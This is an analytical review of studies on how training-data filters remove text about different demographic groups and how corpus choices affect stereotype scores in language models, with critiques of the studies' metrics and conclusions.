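In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) grouped text by the people it mentions. They took five samples of about 100,000 English web pages each and linked the names in them to Wikidata, a public database that records people's gender and place of birth. They ran seven filters and counted the mentions each one removed. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonized countries and some minorities within Western countries, such as African Americans.

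| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
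| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The blocklist removed more Western than post-colonial names among both men and women, and the toxicity classifiers did the same among women. Only the slur list consistently removed more post-colonial than Western names. The study concludes that filters make vulnerable groups less visible. Its figures support this for women under the five filters that target harmful text, but mostly not for people of post-colonial origin.

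All seven filters would pass the four-fifths rule. The lowest ratio is 0.83, for the quality classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit, which kept 55.4% of mentions of Western men and 66.9% of mentions of Western women. The blocklist has a ratio of 0.97, yet it removed mentions of Western women 2.6 times as often as mentions of post-colonial men. The disparity looks much larger in removal rates than in retention rates because the blocklist removes few mentions, just as a lender that refuses very few people looks worse when refusals are compared instead of approvals.

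The reasons for removal differ too. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, but it was not among the five most common before filtering. The phrases that most often triggered the slur list included "slave" and "married to", so the list must have caught many ordinary sentences about history and families.

Quality classifiers removed far more text than the other filters but could not replace them. The one trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of those that the harm filters had flagged, so the flagged share of the remaining text rose by about a quarter. Removing abuse therefore doesn't explain why this classifier removed text associated with men at a higher rate.

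### Rates among sentences already flagged

A later audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), reports much larger gaps. It tested four filters on web sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin: the C4 blocklist, Hatebase, Dolma's toxicity classifier and HateBERT, a model retrained on posts from banned Reddit communities. It also tested three guardrail models, which check requests and answers while people use a chatbot.

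According to the study, among 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, the blocklist flagged 76.8% of transgender mentions and 48.5% of cisgender ones. These are not removal rates for all mentions, just as a lender's refusal rate among people whom at least one of four lenders had refused is not its refusal rate for all applicants.

This can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose a crawl has 10,000 sentences that mention transgender people and 10,000 that mention cisgender people. At least one filter flags 500 of the sentences that mention transgender people and 2,000 of those that mention cisgender people, and the blocklist accounts for the share of each group's flagged sentences that the study reports.

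| | Transgender mentions | Cisgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by at least one filter | 500 | 2,000 |
| Flagged by the blocklist | 384 | 970 |
| Blocklist's share of flagged sentences | 76.8% | 48.5% |
| Blocklist's share of all sentences | 3.8% | 9.7% |

In this crawl, the blocklist removes cisgender mentions more often. Applying the four-fifths rule to the flagged sentences would give a ratio of 0.45 (23.2% to 51.5%), but the correct ratio is 1.07 (96.2% to 90.3%). With other numbers in the second row, the true gap could favour either group. The earlier benchmark suggests how unusual the flagged sentences are, since the same blocklist removed at most 4.2% of mentions in any of its groups.

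The published rates don't quite fit the study's description of its sample either. If every sentence had triggered at least one of the four filters, each group's four rates would add up to at least 100%. The rates for cisgender mentions add up to 77%, so some of those sentences must have come from elsewhere or passed the filters under different settings.

The rates still indicate what triggers each filter. The blocklist is mainly sexual vocabulary, and it flagged transgender mentions more often than the other filters did. Hatebase flagged 3.5% of transgender mentions and 5.7% of cisgender ones, which the researchers attribute to a lack of transgender-related terms in its list. Dolma's classifier also flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and HateBERT flagged almost nothing. Stranisci and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that all the filters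 over-flag marginalized groups.

All three guardrail models flagged transgender mentions more often, by factors of 1.5 to 1.8. Two of them agreed moderately well with the blocklist, so they may be flagging the same sexual vocabulary. The comparison uses the same selected sentences, so it doesn't show how often the guardrails would block ordinary text about transgender people.

### Human judgement as the label

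Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences to check whether the flags were justified. They decided whether to remove each one and could describe the harm that keeping or removing it might cause. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

The researchers deliberately chose extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures are not error rates for the filters in normal use, although they resemble the share of Amsterdam's welfare flags that were wrong. Suppose 900 of a filter's 1,000 flags are clear cases, half of which a reader would keep, and 100 are disputed cases, 95% of which a reader would keep. The filter is wrong about 54.5% of its flags, but a sample with equal numbers of clear and disputed cases would put the figure at 72.5%.

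The students agreed on 85% of their decisions. Since both chose to keep most sentences, they would often have agreed by chance, and their score on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46. Similar texts could also receive different verdicts. In the annotations, an advertisement for sexual webcam shows is marked for removal because it treats sex workers as commodities, while an advertisement for call girls is marked to be kept because removing it would make sex workers less visible.

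The study doesn't break these judgments down by group, so an auditor can't use them to test equal opportunity. Testing it would require a random sample of harmless documents from each group, including documents the filter kept.

In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) tested toxicity classifiers on 3,405 real sentences containing queer slang, all of which their annotators had judged harmless. Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged 7.81% of them, and a version of HateBERT flagged 31.16%. The classifiers gave high toxicity scores to reclaimed slurs and also to phrases such as "throw shade", which means to insult someone subtly. These are false positive rates, but without the rate for comparable harmless sentences in other slang, they don't show whether the classifiers flag queer slang more often.

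Choosing annotators from the affected group doesn't guarantee a reliable label. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women to judge posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 means chance, 1 means perfect agreement), ranged from 0.06 to 0.21. Only 21 people completed the task, all recruited through AI research groups, and they often had to judge a post without knowing who had written it. More context might have helped, but in interviews the annotators traced their judgments to different personal experiences. A majority vote would give each post a label but hide these differences.

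### African American English in open corpora

Deas and colleagues measured how much African American English, which they call African American Language, remains in 12 open corpora after filtering. The share of documents ranged from 0.007% in RedPajama to about 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered. The share was 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which they used as a baseline because it keeps only highly educational pages.

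They call the dialect underrepresented compared with the US population. That is probably true, but a population share is a doubtful target for a corpus, because many African Americans don't use the dialect and those who do may not use it on web pages. The classifier's errors add uncertainty.

The classifier assigned 447,032 documents in C4 to the dialect without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, so the list removed 37% of them, somewhat less than in the 2021 study. Dropping the list would have raised the dialect's share of the corpus only from 0.07% to 0.11%. Most of the shortage therefore arose before the blocklist was applied, either in the choice of web pages or in C4's other filters.

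More text in the dialect wouldn't necessarily represent its speakers better. The native speakers found features of African American English in some C4 texts, but thought 51% of those texts were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to be written by a human, and others were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. About 12% of the documents that the classifier assigned to the dialect overlapped with hip hop lyrics, which differ from everyday speech.

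The annotators also rated 28.9% of the texts left after the blocklist as inappropriate for a language model to produce, and 24.5% as reinforcing stereotypes. Both rates were higher without the blocklist, so it removed some of the text it was meant to. But the annotators agreed no more than chance would predict on which texts were stereotypical, so the 24.5% figure might be quite different with other annotators.

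The researchers then compared how 16 automated language, toxicity and quality filters scored web texts in African American English and in White Mainstream English. Thirteen gave the African American English texts lower average scores, making them more likely to be removed. The test compared average scores, as lenders do with the standardized mean difference, so it doesn't measure how many documents each filter would discard at a given cutoff.

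Part of the gap may come from length, since the African American English texts were about a third shorter on average. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) found that eight of the nine model-based filters they examined gave longer pages higher scores. The type of text also matters, since within African American English, 11 of the 16 filters favoured transcripts of conversations over lyrics and social media posts. A fairer comparison would use the same type and length of text in both dialects, which is a form of conditional parity. An auditor would then have to decide whether giving short, informal posts lower scores is legitimate or part of the problem.

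### Mentions, authors and the abuse that equal rates would keep

Grouping documents by the people they mention doesn't reveal whose writing a filter removes. Lucy and colleagues avoided this problem by using the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites, where creators describe themselves. They could compare occupations and regions, but they didn't study race or gender because people state these less often on such pages.

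In a simulation that removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, a classifier modelled on GPT-3's removed 33% of pages from home inspectors' sites and 24% from realtors'. It favoured pages from news correspondents and game developers. Such filters partly select for topic, so they remove more of the writing of people whose work Wikipedia and Reddit users seldom discuss. One filter meant to keep only English pages was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, partly because the Eastern Asian pages more often included text in another language.

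Removing a page from a training corpus isn't always a loss for its author. Unlike a loan applicant, who has asked for a loan, a website's owner hasn't asked to be in the corpus and may object on grounds of copyright or consent. Keeping a page can also be worse for the people it mentions than removing it.

The main argument against requiring equal removal rates is that abusive pages may be more common among those that mention one group than among those that mention another. Suppose 1,000 pages mention group A and 1,000 mention group B, and 50 of the pages about A and 300 of the pages about B are abusive. A filter that made no mistakes would keep 95% of the pages about A and 70% of the pages about B, a ratio of 0.74. To equalize the rates, the developers would have to keep 250 abusive pages about B or discard 250 harmless pages about A. The perfect filter satisfies equalized odds, as does a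 lender that predicts every outcome correctly.

Comparing error rates is therefore a better test than comparing removal rates, as long as the labels separate abuse from text about abuse. A victim's account of an attack may repeat the attacker's words. *Towards Safer Pretraining* makes a similar distinction, sorting harmful pages into "topical" and "toxic" by intent. If annotators ignored intent and marked every page containing a slur as harmful, a blocklist of slurs would appear to make no errors even though it also removed victims' accounts.

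Few outsiders can run any of these tests on a commercial model. Some companies say they filter their training data for safety, but according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, none of them describe their methods or how much they remove. An auditor needs the discarded documents as well as the corpus. Dodge and colleagues had C4's discarded documents only because its developers had published the scripts for rebuilding the corpus.

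## Associations in text and the behaviour of trained models

Researchers who study what a model learns from filtered text usually start with associations, the tendency of some words to appear near others. If "nurse" often appears near "she" in a corpus, a model may learn to predict that a nurse is a woman. Counting what a filter removes doesn't measure this effect of the text that remains.

### Co-occurrence and chance

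Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. For words u and v,

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

where P(u) is the probability that a randomly chosen passage contains u, and P(u, v) is the probability that it contains both words. A PMI of 0 means that they occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and each additional point doubles that rate.

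Suppose a corpus has a million passages. "Nurse" appears in 2,000 of them, "she" in 100,000 and "he" in 200,000.

| Pair | Passages expected by chance | Actual passages | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse, she | 200 | 800 | log₂ 4 = 2 |
| nurse, he | 400 | 200 | log₂ 0.5 = −1 |

The two values differ by 3, so relative to chance, "nurse" occurs with "she" 2³ = 8 times as often as with "he". The raw counts differ only by a factor of four because they aren't adjusted for "he" being twice as common as "she".

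PMI does not account for what a passage means. An article that criticizes the stereotype that Italians are lazy strengthens the association between "Italians" and "lazy" just as an insult does, and a "she" near "nurse" may refer to a patient.

### What should the association be?

A PMI difference of 3 can be called bias only relative to a baseline. Suppose that of 1,000 passages about nurses, 800 contain "she" and the other 200 contain "he". If "nurse" should have the same PMI with both pronouns, only about 333 passages would contain "she", because "he" is more common in the corpus as a whole. Equal counts would require 500. If 90% of real nurses are women, matching that share would require 900. The corpus therefore associates nurses with women too strongly by the first two baselines and too weakly by the third.

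For many associations, no real-world statistic could serve as a baseline. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan tested word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words around it. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. For a word w, let s(w) be its average similarity to pleasant words minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones. The association between two sets of words, X and Y, is then

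d = (average s in X − average s in Y) / (standard deviation of s across both sets)

This measure of association has the same form as the standardized mean difference that lenders use to compare credit scores. By this measure, flowers are more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects are, which is harmless. Names common among European Americans are also more strongly associated with pleasantness than names common among African Americans. The formula is the same in both cases, so it can't determine whether an association is harmful.

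A third position is that neither equality nor real-world statistics suits every purpose. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that treating groups identically is sometimes a mistake. For example, US law lets a synagogue restrict its search for an executive director by religion, and members of some religious groups have stronger asylum claims than others. The researchers reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring such differences.

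They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which require a model to distinguish between groups. Suppose a model correctly identifies the difference in 600 of 1,000 such questions, and wrongly distinguishes between groups in 200 of 1,000 questions where it should treat them alike. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000 = 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75. A model that always treated groups alike would score 0 on difference awareness, but could appear perfectly fair on most older benchmarks.

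GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on older benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures. Telling models to be unbiased usually lowered their difference awareness. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to be unbiased, it answered that neither sex was. These models date from 2024, and half of the benchmarks depend on contestable value judgements, such as who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

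*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a different explanation for the low scores. Ten models did significantly better when they had to identify relevant differences between groups before making a decision. This suggests that models have often learned about the differences but default to equal treatment. If so, removing group differences from a corpus wouldn't teach a model when they matter. It could also make stereotypes harder to recognize, since a model can't recognize the stereotype linking women with shopping unless it has learned that people make that association.

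### When stereotypes appear in training

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured stereotypes in more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. They relied mainly on two benchmarks of paired sentences. StereoSet includes "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". CrowS-Pairs includes "Old people can't learn new tricks" and a version about young people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length.

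In OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the score rose most sharply in the first 6.82% of pretraining, when general language ability was also improving quickly. The score then changed little, even during post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions.

The researchers also compared each model's preferences with PMI in a sample of its own corpus. For each pair of sentences, they subtracted the PMI of the anti-stereotyped wording from that of the stereotyped wording. They counted words within 40 words of each other as occurring together, and controlled for word frequency and sentence length. At the start of training, these differences did not correlate positively with the model's preferences. From step 2,000 onward, the correlation was significant on both benchmarks, in OLMo 2 1B and in another open model, Pythia 1B. This fits the idea that models learn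 stereotypes along with other common word patterns, but a correlation can't show that changing the text would change the model.

Other kinds of bias can appear much later. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia-6.9b with sentences from WinoBias, a benchmark in which a pronoun refers to one of two people identified by their jobs. They asked the model for one person's gender. Its performance when the answer was "male" and when it was "female" diverged only after about 80,000 of 143,000 training steps. Stopping training at that point would have nearly closed the gap on one measure, but lowered accuracy on a language test by 1.7%. The difference in timing may arise because answering a question is harder than preferring one sentence to another.

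### What a stereotype score measures

The paired-sentence benchmarks treat 50% as neutral, so their baseline is equal association. But an untrained model doesn't score 50%. At step 0, OLMo 2 1B preferred the stereotyped sentence in 46% of all CrowS-Pairs examples and in only 23 of the 111 about religion. An untrained model gives every token a similar probability, so its preferences probably depend on how the tokenizer splits each sentence. After 20,000 steps, the religion count had doubled to 46 of 111, or 41%. By the benchmark's standard, the model was still anti-stereotyped on religion, although training had moved it a long way towards the stereotypes.

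A model can also assign a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence for reasons other than bias. For example, it might rate "Old people can't learn new tricks" as more likely than the version about young people because the sentence resembles the proverb about old dogs.

Scores for single traits are especially unstable. Yahia and colleagues compared ten copies of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training text. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, but scores for physical appearance, which has 72 pairs, varied by 19 percentage points.

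A third benchmark, BBQ, asks multiple-choice questions, but some models kept choosing the same letter whatever the question was. Because BBQ spreads stereotyped answers about evenly across the letters, a model that always answered "A" would get a bias score near zero. That score would reflect the model's inability to do the test and wouldn't be evidence of fairness.

Even a stable score may be a poor guide to ordinary use. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) cites criticism that tests based on fixed templates may not predict how models behave in practice. A model's preference for a sentence about lazy Italians doesn't show that it would reject an Italian's loan application.

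### Twenty-five recipes for a corpus

Yahia and colleagues tested 25 models with a billion parameters each to see whether the choice of training text matters. The models had the same design and training budget but were trained on different mixtures of web pages, code and other sources, or on text selected with different quality filters.

| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon+CC | 56.05% | 61.68% |
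| Falcon+CC, top 10% by quality | 59.75% | 63.68% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.15% | 61.92% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by quality | 57.30% | 62.92% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by educational value | 55.40% | 60.30% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by educational value | 52.00% | 59.97% |

The same kind of quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points on the other, but raised the StereoSet score on both. The effects of mixing corpora were just as unpredictable. A model trained on a blend of 75% DCLM-Baseline and 25% Dolma 1.7 scored 63.49% on StereoSet, higher than models trained on either corpus alone. Removing Reddit from Dolma 1.7 brought gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved race scores in opposite directions.

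Some of these changes may be noise. The researchers tested only one seed for each recipe, and the changes of 3.70 and 1.85 points are both smaller than the 3.94-point range among the ten seeds of the smaller Pythia model. The results therefore don't establish that quality filters make one corpus more stereotyped and another less so.

Using the educational filter to keep the top 10% of DCLM-Baseline lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.75 points, and keeping the top 3% lowered it by 7.15, far more than the variation between seeds. StereoSet scores also fell, by less than two points. But a model trained on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus built with the same kind of filter, scored 57.19% on CrowS-Pairs, so the effect may not carry over to other corpora. FineWeb-Edu also had the smallest share of African American English in Deas and colleagues' audit, so a filter that lowers stereotype scores could also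 exclude a dialect.

### Does the dataset matter more than the model?

In a much larger comparison, Ghate and colleagues examined 131 CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, trained on 26 datasets. They used versions of the 2017 test to measure associations between groups and pleasantness in words and images. The choice of dataset was the best predictor of the size of d. Model architecture, number of parameters and dataset size had no significant effect.

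Models trained on heavily filtered datasets tended to have higher values. Those trained on data selected by a neural network averaged 0.608 higher than those trained on CC12M, whose developers had replaced people's names with the word "person".

Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for performance can amplify social bias, but their evidence does not fully support this. They estimated a single effect for each dataset across all the tests, including harmless ones such as flowers against insects and musical instruments against weapons. More capable models generally had stronger associations on these tests, so a good filter might raise the average partly by strengthening harmless associations, such as the one between flowers and pleasantness. The estimate also counts a stronger association between women and pleasantness as more bias, and many people would disagree about whether that is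 harmful. Separate estimates for race, gender and age would be more informative.

These findings are consistent with those from the 25 recipes, where overall CrowS-Pairs scores varied by 7.75 points, about twice as much as among the seeds. Training data affect stereotype scores, but knowing only that developers filtered a corpus for quality isn't enough to predict whether the filtering will raise or lower them.

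### Editing the text and retraining

Whole corpora differ in many ways at once, so a more direct test is to edit particular documents and repeat part of the training. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with OLMo 2 models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They chose WinoBias sentences that a model got right only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. In documents that mentioned the professions in these sentences, they changed every stereotyped pronoun to the other gender. They then retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint on the edited text and compared it with one retrained on the original text.

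The gap in accuracy between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences shrank in both models, for both mostly male and mostly female professions. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation with PMI, because the rest of the text and its order stayed the same. But the researchers measured the effect immediately after a short period of training. For the smaller model, this period ended at step 6,000 of about 1.9 million, so later training on the original text could have restored the bias.

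A companion experiment on facts suggests that co-occurrence explains only part of what a model learns. To stop a model from learning that Paris is the capital of France, for example, the researchers replaced documents that mentioned both. Accuracy on such facts fell but remained 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common answer would achieve. Replacing every document that mentioned either term prevented the learning completely, but required replacing 17 to 44% of the documents. If stereotypes work the same way, a developer could break up every pair of words with a high PMI and still leave much of the stereotype in place.

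### After prompting and post-training

Most people use a model through prompts, after its developers have finished post-training. Earlier studies often found little connection between a model's biases before and after developers adapted it to a task, but most examined older models that fill in missing words, and many used different measures before and after adaptation. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) applied the same measure throughout to four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how much more often a model chose that occupation when the pronoun was "he" than when it was "she". They calculated this first from the model's raw next-word probabilities, then from its answers to multiple-choice prompts.

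The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model, so the pattern across occupations persisted. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the bias, and would be exactly 1 even if prompting halved the bias for every occupation. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell by more than half, from 22.0% to 9.9%, with an ordinary prompt that didn't mention fairness.

None of the prompting methods tested for reducing bias worked consistently across models and traits. One method replaces potentially biasing terms with neutral placeholders before asking the original question. It cut the average bias in Llama 3 8B from 27.8% to 5.7% and weakened the correlation to 0.69, but in Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B the correlation stayed above 0.9.

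Yahia and colleagues looked inside several small models to see what post-training changes. They added noise to the word for a group, such as "Italy", which disrupted the model's preference for one sentence over another. They then restored the model's internal activity at one point at a time to see where the preference came back. The points that mattered most for restoring it were much the same before and after post-training, but the strength of the preferences changed. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 1B and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2 1B. Their conclusion that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining is too strong, because they did not test post-training designed to remove stereotypes.

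### When toxic text helps

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that removing toxic text makes a model safer. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, they trained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of C4, the clean text, and varying amounts of posts from the online forum 4chan, up to 25% of the total. They then used several methods to make the models less toxic. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100, given by an automated classifier to the models' continuations of passages from the ToxiGen benchmark.

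| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxic text. Adding 4chan posts to the training data made the untreated model more toxic but made every treatment more effective. With steering, the best share of 4chan text was about 10%, and larger shares gave worse results.

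Li and colleagues think a model needs enough examples of toxicity to represent it separately from other concepts. They illustrated this with a tiny artificial model that had to learn more patterns than it had dimensions to represent them. Patterns that were rare in training overlapped more with others, so changing one would also have affected the others. In the language models, a simple classifier detected toxicity from internal activity slightly more accurately when the models had been trained on 4chan data than when they had not.

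Strong steering reduced the toxicity of the model trained with 10% 4chan text to 2.6, but raised its prediction loss on ordinary web text from 2.62 to 3.23. The experiment measured overall toxicity, not stereotypes or differences between groups, so a model could become less toxic on average and still produce more abuse about one group than another.

### Judging a corpus from its text

A reader can tell from the text alone that a passage is demeaning, false or illegal, and publishing a corpus can spread such passages whether or not anyone trains a model on it. But the text isn't enough to judge whether a corpus is harmful to a model's users, because it doesn't determine how the model will behave. In the 4chan experiment, the corpus with 10% 4chan posts is worse for someone who uses the untreated model and better for someone who steers it.

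A strong association is still a reason to investigate, much like a low adverse impact ratio in lending. The correlations with PMI and the pronoun experiment suggest that such associations can affect a model. A developer could test whether they do by comparing models trained with and without the text, after the usual post-training. Li and colleagues needed less than 12 hours on 16 graphics processors for each of their models, but repeating this at the scale of a leading commercial model would be far more expensive.

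Nobody knows how well results from small models predict those of much larger ones. The experiments that varied whole corpora used language models with only about a billion parameters. Patel and colleagues found that when a sentence didn't reveal a person's gender, Pythia-6.9b assumed one more readily than a version with 160 million parameters. Elbouanani and colleagues tested 16 models, from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, by changing only the politician, country or company named in a sentence. They found that bias increased with size, but that training models to follow instructions reduced it. A large commercial model has more parameters and more post-training than the small models in the corpus experiments, so its biases could be stronger or weaker than theirs.
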